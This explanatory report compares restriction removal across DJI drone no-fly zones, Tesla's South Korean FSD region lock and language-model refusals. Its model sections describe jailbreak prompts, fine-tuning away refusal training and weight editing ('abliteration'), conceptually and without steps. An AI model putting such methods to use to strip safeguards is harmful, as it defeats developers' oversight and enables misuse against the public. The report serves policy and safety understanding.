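# Removing restrictions from deployed AI systems: firmware changes, jailbreaks and fine-tuning

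## What a restriction on a deployed AI system is, and what removing it means

A restriction on a deployed AI system is a limit that its maker, a device manufacturer or model developer, places on something the system is technically able to do. A system is deployed when people outside the company are using it. Some users ask the maker to lift a restriction, while others remove it themselves. Those who remove it are modifiers, people who change a system after release, either for personal use or to share the changed version.

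Drones, cars and language models can all have restrictions. For years, drones from the Chinese manufacturer DJI could not take off in certain zones without special authorisation, and the strictest rules applied around airport runways, according to the trade publication Sensors and Systems. DJI (2025) has since announced that all its remaining no-fly zones would become warnings. A region lock disables a built-in function according to where the product was sold or is in use. In South Korea, one turns off Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, in cars from the company's Shanghai factory. Yet Tesla builds the same computer into every car, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers*. A language model will usually decline a request for help with making a weapon, even when its training text contained much of the answer.

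### Latent and absent abilities

In all three cases the ability is latent, meaning that the system has it but the maker has blocked its use. An absent ability is one the system never had. A drone without a camera, for example, cannot film, whatever anyone does to its software. The difference determines how much work a modifier has to do. Someone who gets past the block on a latent ability has the full ability as the maker built it, but would have to get an absent ability from somewhere else.

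This distinction is harder to make for language models, because developers don't install their abilities one by one. Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase of training on a very large body of text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has it. A developer who wants a model to lack an ability therefore has to keep the relevant material out of the training text. Such filtering has had mixed results so far. Filtering out whole fields of science or engineering seems to give durable protection, but filtering for simpler tendencies such as toxicity does not, and one attempt on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model, was ineffective. Models can also infer general facts from scattered pieces of information, so removing the obvious documents may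 not be enough.

An ability that a system lacks can be added later. A modifier with suitable examples can train it into a model, and IBM's *What is firmware?* points out that a software update can add capabilities to a device without changing its hardware. Calling an ability "absent" is really a claim about how hard it is to add, so a maker who relies on that absence should have some estimate of the effort an outsider would need.

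### Removal and bypass

Removing a restriction means making a lasting change that stops it from working, whereas a bypass gets around it for one request or one use and leaves it in place for the next. In everyday language, people call both "jailbreaks". Kaspersky's *Jailbreak*, an entry in the security company's encyclopedia, gives the word's two current senses as gaining control of a device that the manufacturer withheld and wording a prompt so that an AI model answers a request it should decline. Jailbreaking a phone is normally a removal, while a jailbreak prompt to a hosted model is normally a bypass, since the next conversation begins with the safeguards intact.

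The Korean Tesla case is close to the line between removing a restriction and bypassing it. Police in Seoul booked 80 people for activating Full Self-Driving, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police book 80 people for illegally activating Tesla's Full Self-Driving mode* gives the police definition of jailbreaking as "forcibly removing software restrictions set by the manufacturer". The suspects used a small device that connects to the car's internal network and bypasses the lock from there. The lock itself presumably stays in place and would work again if the owner unplugged the device. But removal is the better description, because the device can stay connected from one drive to the next and so has a lasting effect. A prompt can also come close to removing a restriction. Once it circulates online and works every time, the people who have it are in much the same position as if the restriction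 were gone, until the provider blocks it.

### Why makers restrict their products

DJI called its flight blocks a "voluntary built-in safety feature" in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *DJI Stops Automatically Blocking Drone Flights Over Airports and Military Bases*. The Korean lock has a legal basis. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, a trade agreement exempts American-built Teslas from Korean safety certification, but the Chinese-built Model 3 and Model Y have not passed it, so only 47,458 of the 229,311 Teslas on Korean roads can lawfully use the system. Commercial restrictions enforce payment. For example, Tesla's two-seat Cybercab will not run without a subscription of $299 a month, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving (TAD) lands approval in Italy, its 12th EU country* (2026). Content restrictions limit what a system may produce. Kaspersky says developers build filters to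 stop outputs such as deepfakes and confidential data.

The reason for a restriction determines how it ends. A legal restriction can lapse in a day. Italy gave Tesla's system provisional approval on 20 November 2026, and Teslarati expected Tesla to deliver it there shortly by remote update. Tesla Mag's *FSD en Europe et en France* (2026) found that, on the same date, Tesla's French site still described the function as unavailable in France. DJI's safety restriction ended when the company chose to leave the decision to pilots. A maker can also lift a restriction case by case for users who meet stated conditions, which is known as authorised unlocking. DJI's *Get The Facts* describes how pilots used to apply, wait for a manual review and receive an unlocking licence.

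Maker and user may disagree about which reason explains a restriction. Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access* reported that some Korean owners had paid over $6,000 for a package that their cars will not run. Such an owner may well have a commercial grievance about a restriction that the transport ministry considers a safety rule.

### Firmware, signatures and updates

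Firmware is the software stored in a device that runs its hardware and enforces many of its limits. NIST, the US standards institute, lists several official definitions in its glossary entry *firmware*, and they disagree on whether firmware can change while it runs. For understanding a restriction, it is more useful to know who can replace the firmware.

Makers use cryptographic signing to control which firmware a device runs. The maker uses the firmware file and a secret key to compute a short string of data, the signature. The device holds a matching public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to produce them. It checks the signature before installing or starting the firmware, and the check fails if even one character of the file has changed. Firmware that a device accepts only after this check is called signed firmware. Someone may still manage to write a modified version,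 but getting the device to run it becomes the hard part. The signature protects only the file. The secret key can leak, the checking code can contain a mistake, and outside signals can reach the device without changing the file.

A remote update lets the maker replace firmware over a network after the sale, and it can loosen a restriction as easily as tighten one. It only reaches products that connect and accept it. This limit matters for a drone, which can fly without an internet connection, but much less for a car in regular contact with its manufacturer.

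### Weights, refusals and who holds the model

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. A large model has billions of weights, and none of them can be read as a rule the way a line of firmware can. Developers therefore use refusal training, in which the model is given certain kinds of requests paired with replies that decline them. This training adjusts the weights until the model also declines similar requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them remains in the weights.

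Refusal training is usually a form of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Anyone who can fine-tune the model can therefore train it to stop refusing. Fine-tuning for some other purpose can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cites research in which harmless and widely used datasets had this effect. A modifier can also suppress refusal without any training by editing the weights directly, a method called abliteration.

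All this depends on access. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, and users send it requests but don't hold the weights. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from a model that no outsider can use to one whose weights, data and code are released with no conditions on their use. At one of the middle levels, users can still change a hosted model by fine-tuning it through an interface, which some providers offer, while the weights stay on the server. Casper and colleagues note that several published demonstrations of tampering used such an interface.

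Movement along this scale goes one way because, as Tse and colleagues observe, a developer can open a proprietary model at any time but cannot close an open-weight model afterwards.

### Where enforcement can happen

A maker can enforce a restriction at five places, and many products use more than one.

- On the maker's server. The provider of a hosted model can screen requests and answers as they pass through, and can change the screening without touching anything the user owns.
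- In software on the user's device, such as firmware or an app. A content filter that a developer ships alongside an open-weight model belongs here too, because it runs on the user's computer. Casper and colleagues call such filters trivial to disable, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same judgement.
- In a protected hardware component, typically a chip that holds keys or performs checks and that the owner cannot rewrite through ordinary software. Such chips can have flaws of their own. In 2023, Tom's Hardware recalls, researchers used one in the processor behind Tesla's media system to unlock certain paid features, though they did not confirm that every premium feature was within reach.
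- In a model's learned behaviour. The refusal is part of the weights and travels with every copy.
- Only in a licence. BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience project, is available for download with its data and code under conditions on use. The conditions give the developer a legal claim against someone who ignores them, and nothing in the software stops that person.

Developers of the leading closed models restrict them through training, classifiers that screen content, and enforcement of usage policies. Once a model's weights are published, people can run it without the developer's server, and any filter is software on their own machines. Only the learned behaviour and the licence remain. Two products can therefore contain the same model, with the same refusal training, and still differ greatly in how well the restriction holds.

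### Four questions to ask of any restriction

The first thing to establish is where a restriction is enforced, because this largely determines who has both the access and the means to remove it. The owner of a device has physical access to it. Anyone can access an open-weight model, but Tse and colleagues argue that the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Bengio and colleagues add that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards.

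That reassurance holds only if one person can't package a removal for others. If someone can, the average user's skill hardly matters, because the restriction has to withstand the most skilled modifier. Ready-made devices for unlocking Teslas cost around €500, Electrek reported, and need almost no expertise. Modified models are easier to distribute, because each car needs its own device, whereas a model is a file. Tse and colleagues warn that once one person has stripped a model's safeguards, the altered copy can spread to many others. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Each person who downloads a very large model still has to pay to run it, but doesn't have to remove the safeguards themselves.

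The last question is whether the maker can detect a removal and reverse it. Tesla has done both, by remotely identifying cars with unlocking devices and switching the system off. Providers of hosted models have even more control, because the product never leaves their servers. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month and which the company could not recall. The nearest substitute for a recall is a takedown by a host, a platform such as Hugging Face that stores and distributes models, firmware or modification tools made by others. Bengio and colleagues consider taking down a modified model a significant barrier to casual users, but copies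 on private computers remain, so a developer may know about a removal and still be unable to reverse it.

| Question | DJI drone near an airport, before the change to warnings | Chinese-built Tesla in South Korea | Open-weight language model that declines a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does enforcement happen? | In the flight app and the firmware of controller and aircraft | In the car's software, with remote checks by Tesla | In the model's learned behaviour, with a licence alongside |
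| Who can reach that point? | The owner, given enough skill | The owner, through the car's internal network | Anyone who downloads the weights, though the largest models need costly hardware |
| Can one person package a removal for others? | In principle, as altered software | Yes, as a plug-in device | Yes, as a modified copy of the model |
| Can the maker detect and reverse it? | Doubtful while the drone stays offline | Often, though owners trade tips on hiding the records | Detection is patchy; reversal is impossible once others hold copies |

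The drone column is based more on the product's design than on recorded cases. DJI told pilots to update the app and the firmware on the controller and aircraft to get its zone system, so the limit is in equipment in the owner's possession.

A "yes" in the table can cover very different amounts of work. The usual measure is tamper resistance, meaning how much effort a removal takes and how much of the system's usefulness is lost. One removal might take weeks and leave a model noticeably worse at everything, while another might take an afternoon without noticeably degrading it. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any open-weight model's safeguards, so they see the practical aim as making harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous.

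## Judging firmware limits on drones

DJI introduced its no-fly zones in 2013, so owners have had more than a decade to test the limits in its drones' firmware. Some paid specialist sellers for ways to remove them. In the Russia-Ukraine war, Russian volunteers have removed the limits from hundreds of thousands of drones, if their own figures are right.

### How the limits work

The flight controller, a small computer inside the aircraft, enforces the limits. It reads the GPS receiver, compass and motion sensors and adjusts the motors to keep the drone stable. It also determines whether the drone may take off and checks an onboard database of no-fly zones, according to *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID* (Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2023). Altitude and speed limits are numbers in the drone's settings, such as a maximum height or a maximum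 rate of climb, and don't require a map.

According to DJI's account in Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*, a drone flying towards a restricted zone slowed down and hovered at the border. If it got inside, it landed by itself, and the pilot could only move it sideways on the way down.

This works only if the drone's position reading is correct, the map is current and the flight controller is running the code DJI wrote. Keeping the map current is harder for temporary restrictions, such as those around a wildfire, because the drone has to go online before the flight to download them.

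Because the owner has all of this equipment, DJI relies mainly on encrypting and signing the firmware. Most owners could not get past that protection, but one skilled person might do it once and sell the result.

### Removals for sale in 2017

A Russian company was already selling modifications that removed limits on drones in 2017. IBTimes UK reported that prices ranged from $200 for lifting a Mavic's 500-metre altitude limit to $550 for a custom circuit board that removed a Phantom's no-fly zones and its altitude and speed limits. The company also offered to let drones start in severe cold, run on other makers' batteries or go back to older firmware. Its advertising included footage of a Mavic climbing to over 2,000 feet at about three times its usual rate.

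The company said in its defence that it welcomed DJI's attention to safety but that limits should follow local laws. This argument has some merit, since a limit that a manufacturer sets for the whole world will be too strict in some places. But it is hard to reconcile with another item on the company's list, the removal of the tighter European rules on power and range.

Christian Struwe, DJI's head of European public policy, replied that the safety systems were "advisory" and meant to help "the average responsible person" fly safely. He warned that disabling one feature might disable others and make the drone unpredictable, and said the warranty would not cover damage from tampering. A buyer therefore paid a few hundred dollars, risked losing warranty repairs and accepted some chance of erratic flight. The drone otherwise kept its abilities and gained new ones. Judged by tamper resistance,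 the restriction was weak, even though very few owners could have removed it without help.

DJI also responded to press reports of unauthorised changes with a firmware update for all its drones. It said the update fixed the reported problems and that it would fix later ones "without further announcement". Outsiders therefore cannot tell from DJI's statements which modifications a given firmware version blocks, which makes the limits hard to judge. Pilots who had paid to have limits removed also had good reason to decline the update, and those who had already installed it could buy a way to return to older firmware.

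### What the 2023 study found

Schiller and colleagues, most of them at Ruhr University Bochum, examined three DJI drone models and their remote controls, and later repeated their findings on the newer Mavic 3. They read parts of the firmware by hand and inspected the circuit boards. They also used fuzzing, which means automatically sending a device many unusual commands and watching for faults. A full run took about nine hours, and the team tested roughly 7.8 million commands. Many faults don't cause a crash, so a second program monitored the pilot's phone app for values that changed when they shouldn't.

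The team found 16 vulnerabilities in four of the five devices. An attacker who controlled the pilot's phone could have triggered 14 of them, and some would have made the drone crash in mid-flight. The vulnerabilities relevant to flight limits gave the researchers privileged access, which DJI keeps from owners, on two drone models and their remote control. One flaw let them change code after the device had checked its signature, so the altered code still ran.

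Schiller and colleagues call this access a prerequisite for disabling the limits. They don't report flying a drone into a no-fly zone, so the study is stronger evidence that the hardest step was possible than that they had fully removed the limits. The signature flaw also depended on a particular radio chip, so it didn't affect the Mavic 3 and Mavic 2 Pro, which used a different one.

The study also examined DroneID, a signal that DJI drones broadcast so that the authorities can find a drone and its pilot, using a receiver DJI sold called AeroScope. The researchers decoded the signal with ordinary radio equipment and found the drone's position, its home point and the pilot's location, all unencrypted. DJI had said the signal was encrypted but later corrected itself. More important for enforcement, the researchers could falsify the pilot's location, blank out some other values and, on one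 model, change the serial number that identifies the aircraft. They concluded that the authorities could not rely on the data. A pilot who had removed the flight limits might therefore also be hard to trace.

DJI fixed all the bugs after the researchers reported them privately, but owners could still use them on drones that hadn't been updated.

### The "1001" firmware

The largest known removal began a few months after that conference. Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* describes a volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front, which opened a Telegram channel in July 2023. Within weeks, the group presented modified firmware for the DJI Mavic 3, which it named "1001".

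The firmware lifts the no-fly zones and the limits on height and distance. It hides the drone from AeroScope by switching off DroneID, and it allows flight without GPS, so an enemy can't mislead the drone with false satellite signals. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* adds that it allows high-capacity batteries. According to Shakirov, nobody can return a drone to its original state after installation. The group has since extended the firmware to other DJI models and had reached version 53 by July 2025.

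The group chose to control who could install the firmware rather than release it as a download. A soldier or volunteer takes the drone to a service centre, where staff install the firmware from a laptop, known as a terminal, that the group supplies and updates from its own server. By August 2024 there were more than 400 centres, in Russia's regions and near the front. Shakirov thinks the group wanted to keep the firmware away from civilians and from Ukraine. Occasional reports of leaked versions suggest that it didn't entirely succeed. The group faced the same problem as DJI, which was how to limit what people can do with software once they have a copy.

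The group's figures for its own output have risen steadily.

| Date of claim | Drones modified, as claimed | Average per day since the previous claim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early August 2024 | Over 90,000 | – | DroneXL |
| 16 August 2024 | 100,000 | Too close together to say | Shakirov |
| 2 March 2025 | 200,000 | About 500 | Shakirov |
| End of May 2025 | 250,000 | About 560 | Shakirov |
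| January 2026 | Over 400,000 | About 630, if the count is the same | Robotics Press |

Nobody outside the group has confirmed any of these numbers. When DroneXL (2024) reported the first, it cited the doubts of Samuel Bendett, an analyst who follows the Russian military, and noted that the number could not be checked independently. Shakirov finds the claims plausible, because 500 drones a day across 400 centres is only one or two each. The last figure is the weakest. Robotics Press' *400,000 Modified DJI Mavics in Ukraine Redefine the Western Procurement Risk Calculus* took it from a post by Bendett, who was passing on what Russian military bloggers had written. The figure covers Mavics that Russia has modified since August 2023, and may include drones with other firmware.

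The exact total matters little for judging the restriction, because even if the developers exaggerated tenfold, they would still have removed the limits from about 20,000 drones by March 2025. DJI opposes military use of its products and has stopped selling to both countries, but buyers get the drones through third parties, and DJI has no evident way to reverse the new firmware once it is installed.

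The distribution system was easier to disrupt than the drones. In July 2025 unknown attackers broke into the group's servers, displayed false messages on the terminals and then shut the servers down. The group told the centres to disconnect their terminals and said it was extremely unlikely that anyone had tampered with the firmware. Shakirov estimated that each day of the stoppage would keep 500 to 560 drones from being converted. The stoppage seems to have been short, since The Record wrote later that month that the attack had disabled the systems "briefly". Drones that already had the firmware would have been unaffected unless the attackers had altered it.

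An earlier attack, in February 2024, hit COS Project, another Russian volunteer effort, which modified remote controls and monitors. Ukraine's military intelligence and the IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer group, both claimed credit for the attack.

Ukrainian counterparts are much less documented. The Record reports that both armies fly DJI drones and that users typically reprogram them to get around restrictions. The Ukrainian outlet 112.ua quotes the communications specialist Serhii Beskrestnov on new Mavic firmware that copes better with jamming, but doesn't say who wrote it. Neither outlet gives a count or describes a network of service centres like Russia's. Ukraine is also trying to replace DJI drones. In September 2026, Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine unveils new Mavic alternative, but Chinese dependence persists* reported on a reconnaissance drone that the manufacturer Vyriy had tested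 with seven military units.

### OnDefend's tests of two newer models

The best evidence that DJI's newer products are harder to modify comes from *DJI Security Assessment* (2026) by OnDefend, an American security company. DJI commissioned the work and needed a good result, because in December 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) put DJI on a list that keeps its new models off the American market. Digital Camera World's *The US never conducted its promised security review of DJI* (2026) reports that the government had not started the review that could have prevented this. DJI is contesting the decision and has asked the FCC to consider OnDefend's findings.

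From 21 October 2025 to 13 March 2026, the testers examined two Air 3S consumer drones and two Matrice 4E business drones, along with their remote controls and apps. They bought the consumer drones without telling DJI and took the business drones from dealers' stock, so DJI is unlikely to have prepared them specially. They tried to jailbreak the remote controls, install older or modified firmware, intercept data and interfere with the radio link. Every attempt to jailbreak the remote controls or modify their firmware failed, and the testers found no workable way to hijack either model of drone.

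They found no critical, high or medium risks, but recorded ten low risks and thirteen lesser observations. Two of the low risks were that the remote controls still exchanged data with the internet in a mode meant to keep flight data local, although the flight app's user data did stay local. Four concerned login tokens, stored keys and a Wi-Fi password that didn't change, and one was weak encryption in the apps' connections. The other three were programming faults in the apps, including one that would let an outsider overload an open network port.

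None of this tells us much about flight limits. The jailbreak result covers only the handheld remotes, which OnDefend calls controllers, while the flight controller that enforces the limits is in the aircraft. OnDefend designed its tests to address American worries about spying, hidden access and hijacking, and it lists no attempt to exceed an altitude limit or enter a blocked zone. DJI had already dropped its enforced zones in the United States before testing began. The thirteen observations also include ways around the self-protection that both flight apps use to hinder tampering. OnDefend didn't rate these as vulnerabilities, but they qualify the headline that tampering failed.

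sUAS News' *Inside the DJI Trust Center* (2026) makes a broader complaint about the security reports that DJI publishes. The client draws a narrow scope, testers and client fix awkward findings during the work, and the marketing then presents a snapshot as a standing guarantee. One such fix occurred here, when DJI patched a default Wi-Fi password that devices shared. Fixing a flaw as soon as someone finds it is good practice, but the final result then describes a product that has had the benefit of the test. OnDefend itself accepts the point about snapshots and recommends a full test for every firmware version.

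Events since then support that advice. On 27 August 2026, the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE published a critical-rated flaw in DJI drones, a built-in password shared across models. The National Vulnerability Database's 2026 entry *CVE-2026-78306* lists the Air 3S among drones whose Wi-Fi password an attacker could overwrite, possibly gaining access to flight commands. Neither flaw removes a flight limit, but the second suggests that OnDefend's five months were not enough to find everything important on a model it had taken apart.

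Even so, DJI has probably made modification harder. In the assessment, a skilled team with months to spare failed to take over the remotes of two current products, whereas the Bochum researchers had succeeded with an earlier one. But the 1001 developers have had years, a stronger motive and many more drones to practise on, so whether modified firmware for the Air 3S or Matrice 4E appears in their service centres would be better evidence.

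### From blocks to warnings in the United States

On 13 January 2025 DJI stopped enforcing no-fly zones in the United States. Mezha's *Drone maker DJI shuts down its system for restricting flights* (2025) describes the replacement, which covers the airspace that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controls. A pilot who approaches a zone now gets a warning in the app and can keep flying. DJI had introduced the same system in Britain and several EU countries in January 2024.

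DJI told Hunterbrook that it had introduced the blocks when small drones were new and regulators needed time to write rules. Drones in the United States now have to broadcast an identity signal, Remote ID, which DJI compared to a licence plate. The company argued that this signal lets the authorities enforce their own rules and that the pilot is responsible for a flight. The FAA confirmed that it does not require manufacturers to build in location-based blocks, known as geofencing.

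Hunterbrook replied that ordinary buyers could now fly drones into airports, military bases and wildfire zones, and that hundreds of sensitive sites might have to pay for anti-drone defences. It added that DJI had once promoted the system as protection for such places, and had blocked flights around Washington in 2015 after one of its drones crashed on the White House grounds. Hunterbrook has an affiliated investment firm that may trade on its reporting. It named companies that sell counter-drone equipment in the article, but stated that the firm held no related positions at the time.

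The article's most vivid example is a collision on 9 January 2025, when a DJI Mini struck a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, where the FAA had restricted flights. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because it happened four days before the change, under the old system. The drone may not have received the new restriction, but the article doesn't establish why it was able to fly there. A comparison of incidents in Britain before and after January 2024 would be more useful, but neither DJI's statement nor the article includes one.

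The critics have a stronger case about careless pilots. Someone determined to fly near an airport could already buy a way to remove the blocks, so they mainly stopped people who didn't know about a zone or hadn't thought about it. Some of these pilots will turn back when they see a warning, but others will dismiss it. Remote ID can help the police find those people afterwards, provided the drone is broadcasting accurate information. Remote ID is separate from DroneID, but the drone itself sends both signals, and the 1001 developers had been switching DroneID off since 2023.

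## Judging region locks on driver assistance

A DJI drone can fly for months without contacting its manufacturer, whereas a Tesla contacts the company regularly. In 2026 Tesla used that connection to find cars whose owners had unlocked Full Self-Driving in places where they weren't allowed to use it, and switched the system off again. A region lock on a car can therefore be fairly effective even if it is easy to bypass.

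### Why the locked function is in the car

The system's full name is Full Self-Driving (Supervised), usually called FSD. It can steer, change lanes and follow a route through city streets, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. A camera inside the car monitors where the driver is looking. South Korean law treats a car with FSD as an ordinary car and holds the driver liable for a crash, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving rolls out in Korea as authorities stress driver liability* (2025).

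Tesla sells cars in countries that approve the system at different times and on different terms. If every car has the necessary computer and cameras, Tesla doesn't need a separate version for each country and can turn the system on when approval comes or the owner starts to pay. It did this in South Korea on 23 November 2025 with a software update for American-built Model S and Model X cars. The transport ministry confirmed that Tesla had unlocked a function it had previously disabled.

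The computers are not quite identical, because Tesla has built more than one generation, but the generation doesn't determine which cars can use FSD in South Korea. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Tesla Korea seeks exemption to unlock FSD for China-made cars*, some American-built cars with the older computer can run it, while Chinese-built cars with the newer one cannot.

The region lock is in the car's software, and the owner has physical access to the hardware around it. Add-on devices send false signals on the car's internal network to make the car enable FSD. Signed firmware does little to prevent this.

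The ready-made devices usually cost around €500, but *80 名特斯拉韩国车主因非法破解激活 FSD 而被移送检方*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, cites media reports that some Korean owners paid about 30,000 won, or roughly $20. If that is right, most of the €500 pays for convenience and the seller's profit. The lock is weak if judged only by the effort needed to remove it.

The researchers who unlocked paid Tesla features in 2023 used a harder method, exploiting what Tom's Hardware describes as a hardware flaw in the car's AMD processor. A maker can replace software remotely but not a chip, so such a flaw may last as long as the car. The plug-in devices are still the greater threat to a region lock, because an owner can use one without understanding how it works.

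### Tesla's remote enforcement

The devices became popular first in Europe, where owners had waited years for approval of a system that some had already paid for. By early April 2026, Electrek was reporting that Tesla had begun to act against the devices. Owners in Europe, South Korea, China and Turkey said that Tesla had woken their cars remotely, found the devices and returned the cars to basic Autopilot, its simpler driver-assistance system. Tesla looks for the devices by checking cars' logs for abnormal behaviour.

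In China, a message in the car told owners that Tesla had permanently banned them from using FSD. The ban also applied to people who had paid for it, so an owner who tried to get early access could permanently lose a feature they had bought. The Netherlands approved FSD that same month, so a Dutch owner who was permanently banned could have had approved access by waiting a few weeks.

One unconfirmed report puts the number of modified cars in China at 100,000, but this figure is too uncertain to show how often the lock fails. The South Korean counts have a clearer origin. They are also far lower, although China has many more Teslas.

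Tesla emailed the owners it had caught, telling them they were "100% liable for any accident that occurs" while they used such a device. It reserved the right to refuse warranty repairs whether or not the device had caused the damage, and described the devices as a cybersecurity threat that could give attackers a way into the car. These are Tesla's own claims, and a court might not accept the one about unrelated repairs. The warnings may still deter owners, because few would want to test them in a dispute over an expensive repair.

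The penalties make up for much of the lock's technical weakness. Someone who removes a drone's altitude limit keeps the benefit as long as the drone stays offline, but a Tesla owner has to keep hiding the device from a company that can inspect the car at any time. The owner could try to keep the car offline, but would lose remote updates and other connected services. Whether the device is worth its price depends largely on how soon Tesla notices it.

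Electrek agrees that Tesla was right to disable the devices, but it objects to how much control the company has. Tesla can wake a car, scan its software and withdraw a paid feature before the owner knows. It could also do so by mistake or for reasons unrelated to safety. Electrek also blames Tesla for the demand for the devices, because the company sold FSD in places where it couldn't deliver it.

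Electrek also complains that Tesla is inconsistent. Tesla had promoted videos by a prominent supporter who, in Electrek's judgement, was clearly using a device to suppress the car's reminders to pay attention. Such a device disables a safety check, whereas a region unlock turns on a function that the local authorities haven't approved. Electrek considers the device arguably more dangerous, which seems right for a system that depends on an attentive driver. How strictly a maker enforces a restriction is therefore a poor guide to how much safety depends on it.

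### The South Korean investigation

South Korea has the best public record of how authorities respond. On 31 March 2026 the transport ministry announced that Tesla Korea had reported a software vulnerability to it as a cybersecurity threat. The ministry warned owners that activating FSD without authorisation was illegal, according to DigitalToday.

Kyunghyang Shinmun's *중국산 테슬라에 허용 안되는 완전자율주행* reports that on 3 April the ministry asked the police to investigate. The ministry made the request public on 23 April, and by then Tesla was remotely disabling FSD on the cars it found. ZDNet Korea's *국토부, 테슬라 FSD 무단 활성화 수사 의뢰* (2026) reports that attempts to activate FSD had fallen sharply during the month, but some owners kept trying. The ministry had counted 85 cases by 28 April.

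Identifying the people involved was harder than counting cases, because privacy law prevents the ministry from looking up individual owners. The police planned to obtain the records from Tesla Korea. The company's connection to its cars, which had allowed it to switch FSD off, was therefore also a likely source of evidence for the criminal case.

On 27 October the Seoul police announced that they had 80 suspects and had seized 21 devices. Some suspects had bought devices from Europe or China. One, who worked in IT, had built his own from publicly available code. Suspects had used online forums to share methods and ways to avoid leaving records in the car. One post recommended the devices as a way to use FSD without paying.

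Press accounts disagree about what the police did with the suspects. Mint's *Tesla FSD crackdown* (2026) uses both "booked" and "arrested". The Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *중국산 테슬라에 'FSD' 몰래 켰다…80명 무더기 송치* reports more precisely that the police referred all 80 to the public prosecution office, which had opened earlier that month and decides whether to bring charges. The report mentions no detention. "Arrested" therefore gives the wrong impression, since the 80 were suspects awaiting a decision on charges.

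The case rests on the Motor Vehicle Management Act. Article 35 bans changing, installing, adding or deleting software without authority if this could affect a vehicle's safe operation. The maximum penalty is two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won, about $15,000. The ministry also cites Article 29, because it considers a car with unauthorised FSD to be below the safety standards and therefore illegal to drive.

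Applying Article 35 to a plug-in device takes interpretation. A defendant might argue that the device only sends signals and leaves Tesla's software unchanged. Prosecutors could answer that the article also covers adding software, and that activating a dormant driving system affects safety however the owner does it. The police treat any activation outside the maker's updates and certification as an illegal modification, but a court would have to settle the point.

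### Why the factory decides who can use it

Korea's trade agreement with the United States exempts American-built Teslas from Korean certification, but those built in Shanghai must meet Korean steering rules. These require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and to turn on the indicator themselves before changing lanes, while FSD changes lanes on its own. Two similar Teslas can therefore be subject to different rules on the same road.

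Some press reports put the number of qualifying cars at 4,292 out of 180,684, and others at 47,458 out of 229,311. Both figures are correct, but they are for different dates.

| Date in 2026 | Teslas in South Korea | Cars eligible for FSD | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of April | 180,684 | 4,292 | 2.4% |
| August | 229,311 | 47,458 | 20.7% |
| End of September | 238,968 | 53,477 | 22% |

The April figure consists of 2,708 Model X cars, 1,193 Model S cars and 391 Cybertrucks, according to The Investor's *Only 2.4% of vehicles eligible, as 85 illegal activation attempts recorded*. In July Tesla released FSD for American-built Model 3 and Model Y cars, which it had sold in South Korea before it switched to Chinese-built cars there. The August count, which a market research firm drew from ministry data, includes 23,744 Model 3s and 15,364 Model Ys, according to Ham Cheol-min (2026) in *국내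 테슬라 10대 중 8대는 FSD 못 쓴다*. The September count of eligible cars comes from a parliamentary hearing that Cho Seung-jin (2026) covered in *테슬라 18만대 FSD 불가*.

The number of eligible cars thus grew about elevenfold in four months, mostly because Tesla released the software for more models. Owners of Chinese-built cars, who include most Model Y drivers, gained nothing. The Model Y is the country's most common Tesla, and fewer than one in ten qualifies.

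The different treatment would be easier to defend if the ministry had tested both groups of cars. According to Segye Ilbo's *테슬라 FSD 국내 6000대… 정부 차원 안전성 시험은 '전무'* (2026), it has done no road safety tests of FSD, even on the American-built ones. The ministry says this is because the manufacturer had certified them to American standards. The lock therefore enforces a real legal difference, but it doesn't show that a Chinese-built Tesla drives any worse. The exemption for American-built cars also doesn't show that the Korean authorities consider FSD safe.

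Many owners consider this unfair. According to Lee Jeong-in's *테슬라 FSD 희망고문 언제까지?*, a petition for fair rules on certifying the Chinese-built cars collected 23,315 signatures in a month, and 98 owners have been suing Tesla Korea for refunds since December 2024. At a hearing in March 2026, Tesla blamed government regulation and argued that it owed no refunds because it had never said when FSD would become available, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Regulation Is the Issue*.

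That defence looked weaker in October. The head of Tesla Korea told parliament that the company had never asked the ministry to test the system, but would cooperate if the ministry set up a procedure (Kim Ki-rak, 2026, *테슬라 서영득 대표 "FSD 검증 요청한 적 없다"*). Tesla Korea also says it twice offered the government a test car, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics (*테슬라 FSD 유럽 임시 승인, 한국은 안전성 판단 보류*), but each side seems to have waited for the other to start the process.

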